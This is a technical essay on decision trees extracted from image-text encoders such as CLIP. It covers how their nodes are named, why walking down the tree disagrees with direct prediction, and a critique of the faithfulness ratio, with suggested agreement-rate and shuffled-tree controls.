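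The names make sense here, but a small change in the distances could have swapped two of them. One of the assignments with a total distance of 6 calls the group of four mammals "animal" and the group of six animals "mammal". The calculation adds up distances and doesn't use the fact that WordNet lists mammals as a kind of animal.

Giving every node a different name also becomes harder as the tree grows. A tree over ImageNet's thousand classes has 999 inner nodes, so it needs 999 different names. If the 90 dog breeds that the organisers added in 2012 formed a single branch, that branch alone would need 89 different names for groups of dogs. Many nodes will get only their second- or tenth-best name, and the finished diagram doesn't show which ones.

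### Odd groupings and odd labels

The node that joins bird and deer in SigLIP's image-only tree is named "avifaunal", an adjective for the birds of a region. Both the grouping and the name are odd. The grouping comes from clustering the image vectors, while the name comes from a separate step, the matching with text, so it would need its own explanation even if the grouping were sensible.

One can check the grouping by ignoring the label and comparing the distances. If deer is closer to bird than to horse in SigLIP's image vectors, the merge reflects something true about the encoder, perhaps that it responds to the outdoor settings that deer and bird images share. If the distances are nearly equal, the merge may mean very little.

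The label is easier to test, because one can rename the node without changing the tree. WordNet's lowest common ancestor of bird and deer is "vertebrate", which fits both, whereas "avifaunal" fits only the bird. This may be because the node's vector is halfway between the two, and the words closest to a midpoint can be words for one of the ends. When Schwalbe and colleagues score trees against human taxonomies, they ignore the matched names and describe each node by the common ancestor of its leaves, so a label like this can't lower a tree's score.

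Keser and colleagues found a similar case in the ResNet-50 tree with 46% accuracy. They describe the tree as first checking whether an object is a "vehicle" and then whether it is "meat", and they attribute the low accuracy partly to how unlike human reasoning this is. But hard traversal compares the picture with each group's average vector and doesn't use the node names, so calling the node "animal" would give the same accuracy. The low accuracy shows that the group averages separate the pictures badly. The word "meat" probably entered the list of candidate names through ConceptNet's facts about what animals are made of.

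Labels are least reliable when the tree comes from images, because its nodes then have image vectors and the candidate names have text vectors. In every version of CLIP that Keser and colleagues plotted, pictures and text lay in separate regions of the space. This gap would be harmless if it moved all the candidate names equally far from the node, but it needn't do so. To see why, treat each vector as the sum of a part for its meaning, s, and a part shared by everything of its kind, g. The similarity between a node p and a candidate name t is then, leaving aside differences in length,

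(s_p + g_image)·(s_t + g_text) = s_p·s_t + s_p·g_text + g_image·s_t + g_image·g_text

The first term is the match in meaning, which is what the naming step should measure. The second and fourth terms are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the choice. The third term depends on the candidate but not on the node, so it raises the score of any word whose vector leans towards the image region. One-to-one matching limits each word to a single use, but WordNet has tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives and a CIFAR-10 tree has only nine nodes to name, so there may be enough such words for every node.

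Direct prediction also compares images with text, and it works well despite the gap, probably because its candidates are much more alike. The gap should add similar amounts to the scores of ten common nouns in the same sentence, while a dictionary that contains "bird", "avifaunal" and "vertebrate" mixes rare words with common ones and broad concepts with narrow ones. For an image tree, one could subtract the average image vector from the nodes and the average text vector from the names before matching them. If the node named "avifaunal" then got a different name, the gap would be the likely cause of the original choice. A text tree doesn't have this problem because its nodes and names lie in the same region.

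*Injection Without Distortion*, by Wu, Su and colleagues, cites research showing that vision-language models perform unevenly at recognising things at different levels of detail, such as "animal" and "dog". Naming inner nodes relies on this ability, since they are supposed to stand for broader concepts than the leaves.

An experiment by Keser and colleagues suggests that image-text encoders handle technical vocabulary particularly badly. They took a CIFAR-10 tree from Wan and colleagues, labelled its nodes with WordNet terms and added each class's ancestors to its description, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". ViT-L/14's accuracy at direct prediction fell from 95% to 52%. Accuracy was 54% with labels from GPT-4 and 92% with labels from the encoder's own extracted tree. Results were worst for classes with ancestors like "non-mammalian vertebrate". If the encoder represents such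 terms poorly, a naming method that relies on it can choose a wrong but more familiar name over a taxonomically correct one.

An odd label can come from the dictionary rather than the encoder. WordNet places "tusker", a colloquial word for an elephant, directly under "mammal", even though it gives "elephant" a more detailed place in the hierarchy. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2026) describes removing "tusker" while cleaning up WordNet's hierarchy for a set of tests. If the word is left in, a node above some elephants could match it very well, and the label would look like a quirk of the encoder.

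### What a binary tree imposes

Because every merge joins exactly two groups, even equally similar classes end up nested, like the three vectors at right angles described earlier. Schwalbe and colleagues report the length of the longest path from root to leaf, averaged over their encoders and types of class vector. The other two columns show the minimum and maximum possible lengths of this path in a binary tree with the same number of leaves.

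| Dataset | Classes | Most balanced tree | Extracted trees | Single long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7 | 20.7 | 99 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 8 | 25.0 | 199 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10 | 51 | 999 |

The extracted trees are lopsided, which makes them much deeper than they need to be. Classes or small groups often join a large group one after another, and each merge adds a level. For ImageNet, depth also varies widely between trees, with a standard deviation of 22.

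People put many breeds side by side under "dog", so a human taxonomy wouldn't have 51 levels between "thing" and a breed of dog. The extracted tree has to merge the breeds in some order, and where the distances are nearly tied, small differences between averages decide that order. A series of merges at almost the same height suggests one group with many members rather than a series of nested categories.

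Wang and Paschke deal with the problem by removing most of the merges. For their *Concept Flow Models*, they cluster the classes' average CLIP image vectors with Ward's method, which at each step merges the two groups whose union least increases the spread within groups. The scikit-learn page *Comparing different hierarchical linkage methods on toy datasets* recommends Ward for noisy data and reports that average linkage works well on cleanly separated round clusters. It also warns that these findings from two-dimensional examples may not apply in many dimensions. Ward requires straight-line distance, so its trees can differ from those of Schwalbe and colleagues even when the class vectors are identical.

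Wang and Paschke then rank the merges by height and delete every inner node below a chosen percentile, attaching its children to the next node up. In the experiments described earlier, they set the percentile so that four inner nodes remained. This keeps four of the nine merges for CIFAR-10 but only four of 99 for CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 tree loses nearly everything the clustering found below the top.

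This suits their purpose, since a classifier that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to make a mistake. As a description of the encoder, the pruned tree is less detailed and keeps only the divisions with the largest merge heights. But a percentile cutoff always removes the same share of merges, however distinct the groups are, so it would delete clear subgroups from a dataset that has many and keep a few arbitrary divisions in a dataset that has none. Wang and Paschke mention an alternative that comes closer to testing each node, which is to measure how accurately a simple linear classifier can separate the node's pictures and prune the nodes where its accuracy is low.

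Even after pruning, each class can have only one parent. A dog is both a pet, like a goldfish, and a canine, like a wolf, but a tree can show only one of these groupings. Wang and Paschke acknowledge that a fixed hierarchy is a strong assumption and may not suit tasks with overlapping categories.

A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, names the remaining nodes. It is given the list of classes in each group and asked for short names that don't overlap. It named one group of birds "Songbirds & Passerines" and a group of human activities "Personal Actions and Instrument Play". These names are easier to read than "avifaunal", and they can cover mixed groups for which WordNet has no useful common ancestor. But like common-ancestor names, they aren't based on the encoder's vectors. A language model can also produce a plausible name for almost any list, which makes a bad grouping harder to notice.

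Wang and Paschke suggest that people may review the trees by hand, mainly in specialised fields, to check that the encoder suits the subject. This is sensible when building a classifier. But if reviewers discard encoders whose trees look wrong, the remaining trees will look plausible partly because they were selected that way, so their plausibility isn't independent evidence that encoders learn human-like hierarchies.

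## Why walking down the tree can give a different answer from the model

Hard traversal of an extracted tree often gives a different answer from direct prediction, even though both use the same class vectors. An example with three invented classes shows why.

### One picture, two answers

In the earlier example, the vectors for classes A, B and C point at 0, 30 and 65 degrees, and clustering joins A and B under a node at 15 degrees. Suppose a picture's vector points at 42 degrees.

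| Vector | Direction | Angle to the picture | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 42° | 0.743 |
| B | 30° | 12° | 0.978 |
| C | 65° | 23° | 0.921 |
| Node above A and B | 15° | 27° | 0.891 |

Direct prediction compares the picture with A, B and C, and picks B by a wide margin. Hard traversal starts at the root, where it chooses between C and the node above A and B. The picture is closer to C, which is a leaf, so the traversal stops there and answers C without comparing the picture with B.

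Every picture between 40 and 47.5 degrees is closest to B, but the root sends it to C. Direct prediction switches from B to C at 47.5 degrees, halfway between their vectors. The root switches from the A-B node to C at 40 degrees, halfway between the node's vector at 15 degrees and C's at 65. For all other pictures between A and C, the two methods agree.

### Mean, maximum and sum

Direct prediction looks for the single most similar leaf, whereas a node's vector reflects all the leaves below it. If m is the mean of a group's unit vectors u_k, a picture x has the similarity

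cos(x, m) = (average of cos(x, u_k)) / ‖m‖

For A and B, the average similarity is 0.861 and the mean vector has length 0.966, so the group's score is 0.861 / 0.966 = 0.891. B alone would have beaten C, but the poor match with A lowers the group's score below C's. Dividing by the length raises the scores of groups whose members point in different directions, because their mean vector is shorter, but here the increase is too small to bring the group above C.

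Vector search engines have the same problem. To avoid comparing a query with millions of documents, they often group the documents into clusters and search only the cluster whose mean is closest to the query. In *Amortizing Maximum Inner Product Search with Learned Support Functions*, Olausson, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) split about 2.6 million text passages into ten clusters and trained networks to estimate the highest score a question would get in each cluster. Choosing by this estimate found the cluster with the best passage at least 10 percentage points more often than choosing by the mean. Some of the gain may come from training the networks on typical questions, which the means don't use, rather than from replacing the mean with the maximum.

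One could also score each node of a class tree by the maximum score among its leaves. If direct prediction picks leaf k, exactly one of the root's two children leads to k. That child has k's score, and the other child has a lower score because k isn't below it. Hard traversal therefore moves towards k, and the same argument applies at every later node until it reaches k. The proof doesn't depend on how the classes are grouped, so it holds for any tree.

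Similarly, if the stronger player always wins each match in a knockout tournament, the best player wins the title whatever the draw. *Learning Optimal Tree Models under Beam Search* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version of this result for searches that keep several branches at each level instead of one.

For soft inference, the variant of the neural-backed decision tree described earlier gives the same guarantee. In effect, each node's probability P is the sum of the model's probabilities for the leaves below it, and the probability of moving from a node to its child is P(child)/P(node). For a leaf k that lies below nodes a and b, the product is

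P(a)/P(root) × P(b)/P(a) × P(k)/P(b) = P(k)/P(root) = P(k)

P(root) is 1 because it covers all the classes, so each leaf gets back exactly the probability the model gave it.

Hard traversal can still give a different answer from the model when it uses sums. The table shows two pictures and a tree with two classes under one node and a third class on its own. The last four columns show which side of the root contains direct prediction's answer and which side hard traversal chooses under each rule.

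| Probabilities in the pair | Single class | Direct prediction | Mean | Sum | Best leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.40 | pair | single | pair | pair |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.40 | single | single | pair | single |

The pair has the same mean (0.30) and the same sum (0.60) for both pictures, so neither rule can get both right. Weak members lower a group's mean, and having many members raises its sum.

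The second picture follows an example in *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009). The paper proves that for any binary tree over three or more classes, there is a set of class probabilities for which hard traversal misses the most likely class, even if every node correctly picks its more likely side. Soft inference gets this picture right because each class in the pair gets 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, less than the other class's 0.40.

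Zhuo and colleagues measured a similar loss in a simulation. They gave each of 1,000 items a random probability of being relevant, placed the items in a random binary tree and scored each node by the probability that it contained at least one relevant item. Even with exact probabilities, hard traversal ended at an item whose probability was on average 0.059 below the best. Near the root, almost every group contains something relevant, so the scores there give little information about where the best item is.

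Best-leaf scoring avoids all these errors, but it doesn't help explain the prediction. Finding the best leaf in each group requires comparing the picture with every class, which already gives the direct prediction before the walk down the tree begins. A step labelled "animal" would mean only that the winning class is an animal.

### Why random trees are a needed control

Ten classes can form 34,459,425 different binary trees. With best-leaf scoring, hard traversal agrees with direct prediction on all of them, so perfect agreement is not evidence for any particular tree.

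With mean vectors, agreement between walking down the tree and direct prediction depends on the tree, though sometimes only slightly. Three classes allow only three trees. If pictures are spread evenly between 0 and 65 degrees, the trees differ from direct prediction as follows.

| Classes merged first | Pictures on which the tree differs from direct prediction | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
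| A and B | 40° to 47.5° | 12% |
| B and C | 15° to 23.75° | 13% |
| A and C | 0° to 15° and 31.25° to 47.5° | 48% |

The first tree, which clustering built, has an agreement rate of 88%. The second tree gets the closest pair of classes wrong but still reaches 87%, so the first tree's rate is weak support for its hierarchy. The third tree also gets the closest pair wrong, and it does badly because it puts the two most distant classes together.

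A useful control is to keep the tree's shape, shuffle the classes among its leaves, recompute the node vectors and measure agreement again. The shape needs to stay fixed because a new tree might also be shallower or more balanced, which would change the number of decisions per picture. The scoring rule also needs to stay the same. If the shuffled trees agree with direct prediction nearly as often as the extracted tree does, the agreement is weak evidence for the extracted groups.

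Earlier research on classification suggests that some random trees can give good results. One family of methods trains a separate classifier at every node of a binary class tree. According to *Building Ensembles of Adaptive Nested Dichotomies with Random-Pair Selection* (2016), Frank and Kramer drew the trees at random in the original 2004 version, assuming that each was equally likely to be useful. *Ensembles of Nested Dichotomies with Multiple Subset Evaluation* (2018) reports that Melnikov and Hüllermeier later found that drawing several random trees and keeping the one with the lowest validation error is competitive with more deliberate ways of grouping the classes.

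One random tree isn't enough, because random trees vary a lot. *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) describes a test with ten shuffled versions of a standard instrument classification. The network trained with the best version recognised instruments about as well as one trained with the real classification, but the network trained with the worst did significantly worse than the baseline.

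Even the best shuffled tree fell short on another measure, because the network's wrong answers tended to be far from the right ones in the tree it had been trained on. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) reports a similar result for image classifiers, whose mistakes were much further from the right class when the researchers randomised the hierarchy. The distance between wrong and right answers can therefore distinguish a real hierarchy from a random one when accuracy can't. In both experiments, though, the networks learned from the tree during training. An encoder like CLIP never saw the extracted tree, so the difference could be larger or smaller for it.

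### Wide groups, scattered pictures and uneven weights

In the first example, the picture was 12 degrees away from its class vector. With a wider group, even a picture that matches its class vector perfectly can go to the wrong leaf. Suppose four classes, P, Q, R and S, are at 0, 19, 37 and 58 degrees. Average linkage merges Q and R first, then adds P, then S. The parent of Q and R points at 28 degrees, so the node above P, Q and R points at 14, the midpoint between 0 and 28.

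A picture at exactly 37 degrees has a similarity of 1 to R, but at the root it is 23 degrees from the group that contains R and only 21 from S, so the tree gives S. Comparing cosine similarities puts the boundary halfway between the two vectors, at 36 degrees, even though one side is a single class and the other is a group that covers 37 degrees. Schwalbe and colleagues list such differences in width, which are common in unbalanced trees, among the reasons the tree and the model disagree.

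The averaging method contributes to this error because P joined the group last and so makes up half of its vector. If all three leaves had equal weight, as in Wan and colleagues' method, the group's vector would point at 18.7 degrees. The picture would then be 18.3 degrees from the group, closer than it is to S, and would reach R.

If four classes join one at a time, their weights in the top node, before rescaling to length 1, are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The two classes that merged first are the most similar pair, but together they count for only half as much as the class that joined last. Pictures of those two classes are therefore at particular risk of being sent down a branch outside the group at a higher node. Averaging all the leaves under a node equally would remove this imbalance without changing the tree. It would not fix the general problem with means, which occurs in the first example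 even though A and B have equal weights.

How often the two methods disagree also depends on how widely the pictures scatter. In the first example, the class vectors set the zone of disagreement at 40 to 47.5 degrees. If pictures of B follow a bell curve around 30 degrees with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about 2% of them fall in that zone. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, about 12% do. Similarly, *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) notes that in search, a cluster's mean represents the cluster accurately if its points are highly concentrated around that mean.

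Some pictures of C also fall in the zone, and for those the tree is right and direct prediction is wrong. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees for both classes, this happens for about 3% of C's pictures, so the tree loses far more on B than it gains on C. If B's standard deviation were 5 degrees and C's were 20, the tree would instead lose about 2% of B's pictures and gain about 9% of C's. Schwalbe and colleagues also note that hard traversal could in theory be more accurate than direct prediction, although in their experiments it is less accurate on average.

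### How errors compound with depth

Hard traversal has to get every decision on the path right. If each decision is right with probability p, independently of the others, a path with d decisions is right with probability p^d.

With p = 0.98, this is 82% for the ten decisions of a balanced ImageNet tree, but 36% for 51 decisions, the average length of the longest path in the extracted trees. For 90% of pictures to reach the end of a path that long, each decision would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. Lopsided trees therefore make mistakes more likely for only some classes. A class that joined at the last merge hangs directly from the root and needs only one correct decision, while classes that merged early inside a long chain need dozens.

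In practice, the decisions at different nodes aren't independent. A blurred picture may be difficult at every node, and then the errors fall on the same few pictures and the total loss is smaller than the formula predicts. The nodes also differ in reliability. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) points out that one poor classifier lowers performance for all the classes below it, so a weak node near the root does more harm than one near the leaves.

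Even if errors at different nodes are not independent, the share of pictures that go wrong is at most the sum of the error rates along the path. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a similar bound for a tree in which each node learns to choose between the winners from the two branches below it. The tree's excess error, meaning its error beyond the lowest achievable, is at most its depth times the average excess error of the nodes' decisions. If that average is 1%, the limit is 10% at depth 10 and 51% at depth 51. These are upper limits for trained nodes, but they show why depth matters even when a tree scores its nodes well.

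Keeping several branches open reduces the error. In Zhuo and colleagues' simulation, keeping 50 branches at each level and returning 50 items cut the average shortfall from 0.059 to 0.011 per item. But this makes an explanation harder to follow, because the user has to trace many paths instead of one.

### When a different answer might be better

Schwalbe and colleagues argue that disagreement with direct prediction, which has so far counted against the tree, can be desirable. They give the example of a coach. Suppose the leaves include many animals and only a few vehicles, none of them a coach. Direct prediction might label a picture of a coach "horse" because that is the closest leaf. Hard traversal first compares the picture with the animals as a group and the vehicles as a group, so it can still place the coach among the vehicles.

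Walking down the tree can give a different answer because a group's vector is the rescaled mean of its members' vectors. If the only vehicles are automobile and ship, with vectors at right angles, and the coach's vector points exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each is 0.71. A similarity of 0.75 to "horse" is then enough for direct prediction to choose the animal. But the vehicle node's vector also points halfway between automobile and ship, so its similarity to the coach is 1. A group's vector can match a picture better than any of its members' vectors do, which is useful if unfamiliar vehicles tend to lie between the familiar ones, as Schwalbe and colleagues assume.

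Wan and colleagues have some evidence that inner nodes work well on unfamiliar classes. They ran their unseen-class test on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures from TinyImageNet. An ordinary network has no inner nodes, so for comparison they scored it by the broad category of its final answer.

| Choice | Ordinary network | Tree node |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 66.08% | 74.79% |
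| Placental or vertebrate | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The tree node is 8 to 16 points better in every row. But its network had extra training with the tree loss, which teaches it to make these broad distinctions, so the gain may come from that training rather than from using a tree. Comparing the tree with direct prediction on the same network would separate the two effects. An extracted CLIP tree has had no such training, so this result doesn't show that its nodes would do equally well.

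If the tree's answer is better, that is a reason to use the tree as a classifier, but it doesn't show that the tree explains the encoder. For example, if CLIP's direct prediction for a coach is "horse", a path down the tree that ends among the vehicles would hide the mistake from someone checking for it.

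## Tree accuracy against direct accuracy in thirteen encoders

Schwalbe and colleagues measured how much accuracy hard traversal of an extracted tree loses compared with direct prediction. They tested thirteen pretrained encoders, including nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA. For every encoder, they built trees over the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and ImageNet, with class vectors from images, from text, or from the average of the two, for a total of 156 runs. They computed the image vectors from training pictures and, in each run, classified separate test pictures both ways.

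Direct prediction always uses the same class vectors as the tree, so the two methods differ only in whether they use the tree. When those vectors come from images, direct prediction compares a test image's vector with the average vector of each class's training images. It therefore needs labelled images and isn't zero-shot in the usual sense.

### Faithfulness ratio, path score and agreement rate

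Schwalbe and colleagues report two main scores. The faithfulness ratio is the accuracy of hard traversal divided by the accuracy of direct prediction. The path score gives partial credit. For each picture, it is the share of the correct root-to-leaf path that the traversal follows before its first wrong turn. They call this score "soft tree inference accuracy", although it doesn't use soft inference.

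Suppose a tree first separates ship from three animals, then frog from the two pets, then cat from dog. Five invented test pictures give these results:

| True class | Direct prediction | Hard traversal | Correct path followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | 3 of 3 steps |
| cat | cat | dog | 2 of 3 steps |
| dog | cat | frog | 1 of 3 steps |
| frog | frog | ship | 0 of 2 steps |
| ship | frog | ship | 1 of 1 step |

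Direct prediction is right three times and the tree twice, so the faithfulness ratio is 2/3, or 67%. The path score is the average of the last column, 60%. But the two methods give the same class for only one of the five pictures, so their agreement rate is 20%. Schwalbe and colleagues don't report agreement rates.

### Results by dataset

The table shows averages over the 39 runs on each dataset.

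| Dataset | Classes | Direct prediction | Hard traversal | Faithfulness ratio | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6% | 82% | 94.2% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| CUB | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% | 36% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.5% | 18% | 26% | 39% |

Hard traversal of the tree is a few points less accurate than direct prediction with ten classes, but it loses nearly three quarters of the direct accuracy with a thousand. Harder images don't explain the larger loss, because direct prediction is more accurate on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, while hard traversal is only about half as accurate on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100.

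The choice of encoder affects the faithfulness ratio much less. Averaged over datasets and types of class vector, the ratio ranges from 50% for ALIGN to 57% for one of the CLIP models, while direct accuracy ranges from 55% to 80%. The most accurate encoder, the higher-resolution SigLIP, has a ratio of 54%, and the least accurate, CLIP's ResNet-50, has 52%. A more accurate encoder therefore gives a more accurate tree, but the tree still loses about the same share of the encoder's accuracy.

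Schwalbe and colleagues introduced the path score to test a more optimistic reading, that the tree usually goes wrong close to the leaves and confuses only similar classes. This seems right on CIFAR-10, but they reject it for the larger datasets, CUB and ImageNet, because the path score stays well below direct accuracy there.

That comparison favors the tree because the path score gives partial credit for near misses and direct accuracy gives none. On CIFAR-10, the path score (89%) is higher than direct accuracy (86.6%), but this doesn't mean that the tree did better. A fairer test would give direct prediction the same partial credit, by measuring how much of the correct path is also on the path to the leaf it chose. Direct prediction's score would then rise, and the gap on the larger datasets would be wider than the published figures suggest.

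### Results by type of class vector

The averages hide large differences between trees from images and trees from text. Each cell below gives direct prediction accuracy, then hard traversal accuracy, with the faithfulness ratio in brackets.

| Dataset | Images | Images and text | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9 → 85.3 (96.9%) | 88.6 → 86.6 (97.7%) | 83 → 74 (88.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 66 → 40.7 (61.2%) | 68 → 45 (66.4%) | 56 → 20.4 (36.0%) |
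| CUB | 75.4 → 42.6 (56.2%) | 68.5 → 21.4 (31.1%) | 4.4 → 0.97 (25%) |
| ImageNet | 68.5 → 26.3 (38.4%) | 71.4 → 24.5 (34.2%) | 62.7 → 3.3 (5.6%) |

The drop in accuracy is most striking for the ImageNet text trees. Direct prediction with the text vectors is right on 62.7% of the pictures, six points less than with image vectors, but walking down a tree built from the same text vectors is right on 3.3%. The text vectors contain enough information to tell the classes apart, but walking down the tree loses nearly all of it.

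Schwalbe and colleagues take the steep fall for text as a sign that text encoders have less stable semantic structures. Another possible cause is the gap between picture and text vectors. A text tree sorts pictures by comparing them with text vectors, whereas an image tree compares them with averages of pictures. Sending new captions down the text tree could separate the two explanations. If captions reach the right leaf much more often than pictures do, the tree describes the text vectors well and the gap is causing the fall.

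Mixing text into the image vectors has no consistent effect on accuracy. It raises the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-100 but halves it on CUB, where direct accuracy falls by only seven points. On ImageNet, it slightly raises direct accuracy and slightly lowers the tree's.

### What two accuracies reveal about agreement

Schwalbe and colleagues describe faithfulness as how well the tree's predictions coincide with those of direct prediction, but their ratio compares only accuracies.

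The faithfulness ratio and the agreement rate can differ widely, as an example from Wan and colleagues' work on classifiers shows. For one of their surveys, they chose blurred pictures on which the tree and the original network always gave different answers. The tree was right on 30% of them, the network was right on another 30%, and both were wrong on the remaining 40%. The faithfulness ratio for this set would be 100%, although the agreement rate is zero, so the ratio alone would not reveal the disagreement. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because they selected the pictures for disagreement.

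The two accuracies do put limits on the agreement rate. Call the tree's accuracy a, direct prediction's accuracy b, and the share of pictures that both get right r. The pictures then fall into four groups:

- both right: r
- only the tree right: a − r
- only direct prediction right: b − r
- both wrong: 1 − a − b + r

The two methods agree whenever both are right and disagree whenever exactly one is. When both are wrong, they may choose the same class or different ones, so the agreement rate is between r and r + (1 − a − b + r).

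The accuracies don't fix r, but they restrict it. It can't exceed the smaller of a and b, and it can't be less than a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. Putting in the extreme values gives

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ agreement rate ≤ 1 − |a − b|

In the five-picture example, a is 40% and b is 60%, so the accuracies alone allow anything from 0 to 80%. The next table applies the formula to some of the published averages, which is valid because limits computed from averages are never tighter than the average of the encoders' own limits.

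| Trees | Faithfulness ratio | Possible agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images | 96.9% | 73% to 97% |
| CIFAR-100, images | 61.2% | 7% to 75% |
| CUB, images | 56.2% | 18% to 67% |
| ImageNet, images | 38.4% | 0% to 58% |
| ImageNet, text | 5.6% | 0% to 41% |
| CUB, text | 25% | 0% to 97% |

The upper limits on agreement prove that the ImageNet image trees give a different answer from the model for at least 42% of the pictures, and the text trees for at least 59%, so neither closely imitates direct prediction. The lower limits are much less informative. Even the CIFAR-10 image trees, with a ratio of almost 97%, could disagree with the model on more than a quarter of the pictures. Since both methods use the same vectors, their right answers probably overlap a good deal, and the true rate of agreement is probably nearer the upper limit. This is a guess, but the agreement would be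 easy to count.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a paper on comparing neural networks with human observers, derives the same upper limit for the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong. The lower limit for this share is |a + b − 1|, because two wrong answers count as a match even if the classes differ. For the CUB text trees, the lower limit is 94.6%, because the tree and direct prediction are both wrong on almost every picture. They might still never name the same bird.

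That paper therefore also corrects for the overlap two observers would have by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the corrected score cannot be high if the observers' accuracies differ substantially. For an encoder with the average accuracies of the ImageNet image trees, it would be at most 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what independent observers would get. The score was designed for observers of similar accuracy, so it is a poor replacement for the faithfulness ratio. Counting identical answers is simpler.

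### When direct prediction barely works

The ratio of tree accuracy to direct accuracy is also unreliable when direct accuracy is low. On CUB, direct prediction with text vectors is right on 4.4% of the pictures and the tree on 0.97%. Random guessing among the 200 birds would be right on 0.5%. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 3.9% for direct prediction and 0.47% for the tree, a ratio of 12%, where Schwalbe and colleagues report 25%. If both methods guessed at random, their accuracies would be equal and the ratio would be 100%, although they would agree on only one picture in 200.

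On CUB, the text vectors contain little information for a tree to preserve or lose, so the higher ratio there (25%, against 5.6% on ImageNet) is not good evidence that the CUB text trees are over four times as faithful. The descriptions are a likely reason, since a list of visual features such as "small beak, grey wings" fits many species. According to an appendix table, Llama 3's lists of such features were the only text used for CUB, but according to the main text they were combined with WordNet's descriptions.

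This also affects the dataset average. The 37% for CUB is the mean of the individual ratios, so the text trees count for a third of it. Dividing the average accuracies (22% by 49%) would give 45%. Without the text trees, the mean ratio would be about 44%, which better reflects how much accuracy a CUB tree keeps when the vectors work.

The ratio of tree accuracy to direct accuracy can also exceed 100%. Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tree would score 101.5% because, after extra training, it was slightly more accurate than the original network. Such a score makes sense as a measure of accuracy retained but not of faithfulness, because a tree can match at most 100% of the model's answers.

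### How researchers measure imitation elsewhere

A surrogate is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, and research on surrogates usually measures accuracy separately from imitation. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for each. Performance degradation compares the two models' accuracies, as the faithfulness ratio does. Surrogate fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two models make the same prediction.

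Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, report this kind of fidelity for decision trees that imitate a neural network. Across six datasets, two of them medical, the trees matched the network on 88% to 91% of examples. They consider such trees trustworthy in most cases and regard perfect agreement as undesirable, because there would then be no benefit to using the network instead of a small tree.

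Their figures aren't a fair target for ImageNet trees. Each prediction was a choice between two outcomes, so even a poor surrogate would agree about half the time, and training had pushed the networks to behave like trees. But the figures show that reporting an agreement rate takes one extra table column.

A model can imitate another closely and still predict outcomes less accurately than a model of the same kind trained directly on those outcomes. In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a neural network predicts medical insurance costs and a linear model learns to copy the network. The copy accounts for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network accounts for 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on those costs accounts for 78%.

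In a second experiment, on house prices, Eshbaugh tested the same network and its copy on middle-income and high-income areas. The copy imitated the network about equally well in both, but it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the high-income areas, which were missing from the training data. Comparing the two models' errors would have wrongly suggested that the copy's faithfulness differed greatly between the two kinds of area.

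*MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing count for image classification with trees. It tests GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and Llama 3.2 11B Vision, three older chatbots that accept pictures. A language model wrote a tree of questions for each dataset and a person corrected it, so the trees weren't extracted from the models being tested. Each chatbot classified images in two ways, by answering one question at each node until it reached a class and by choosing a class directly from the full list. Using the tree was less accurate in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

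They also counted how often each method was right when the other was wrong. The CIFAR-10 results, pooled over the three models, are as follows.

| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,333 | 44.4% |
| Only the tree right | 157 | 5.2% |
| Only the direct answer right | 689 | 23.0% |
| Both wrong | 821 | 27.4% |

The tree's accuracy is 49.7%, which is 74% of the direct answer's 67.4%. From these accuracies alone, the two could agree on anywhere from 17% to 82% of the pictures. The four counts narrow the range to between 44% and 72%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 821 cases in which both were wrong, because their wrong answers may differ. Schwalbe and colleagues could have published the exact rate, since their runs produce both answers for every test picture.

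### The missing random trees

Even with an exact agreement rate, we would still need the comparison with shuffled trees described earlier. Schwalbe and colleagues generated random trees only to measure how much two unrelated trees differ in shape, and didn't classify any pictures with them. We therefore don't know how much of the 94.2% on CIFAR-10 depends on the extracted groups.

Wang and Paschke's experiment with trained trees over CLIP suggests that the control would matter most for small datasets. On CIFAR-10, the random tree came close to the tree built from CLIP's vectors, but on TinyImageNet it reached only 60.35%, compared with 71.24% for the CLIP tree. If untrained trees behave similarly, the high ratio on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about the hierarchy, and the low ratios on larger datasets might still be much better than those of shuffled trees.

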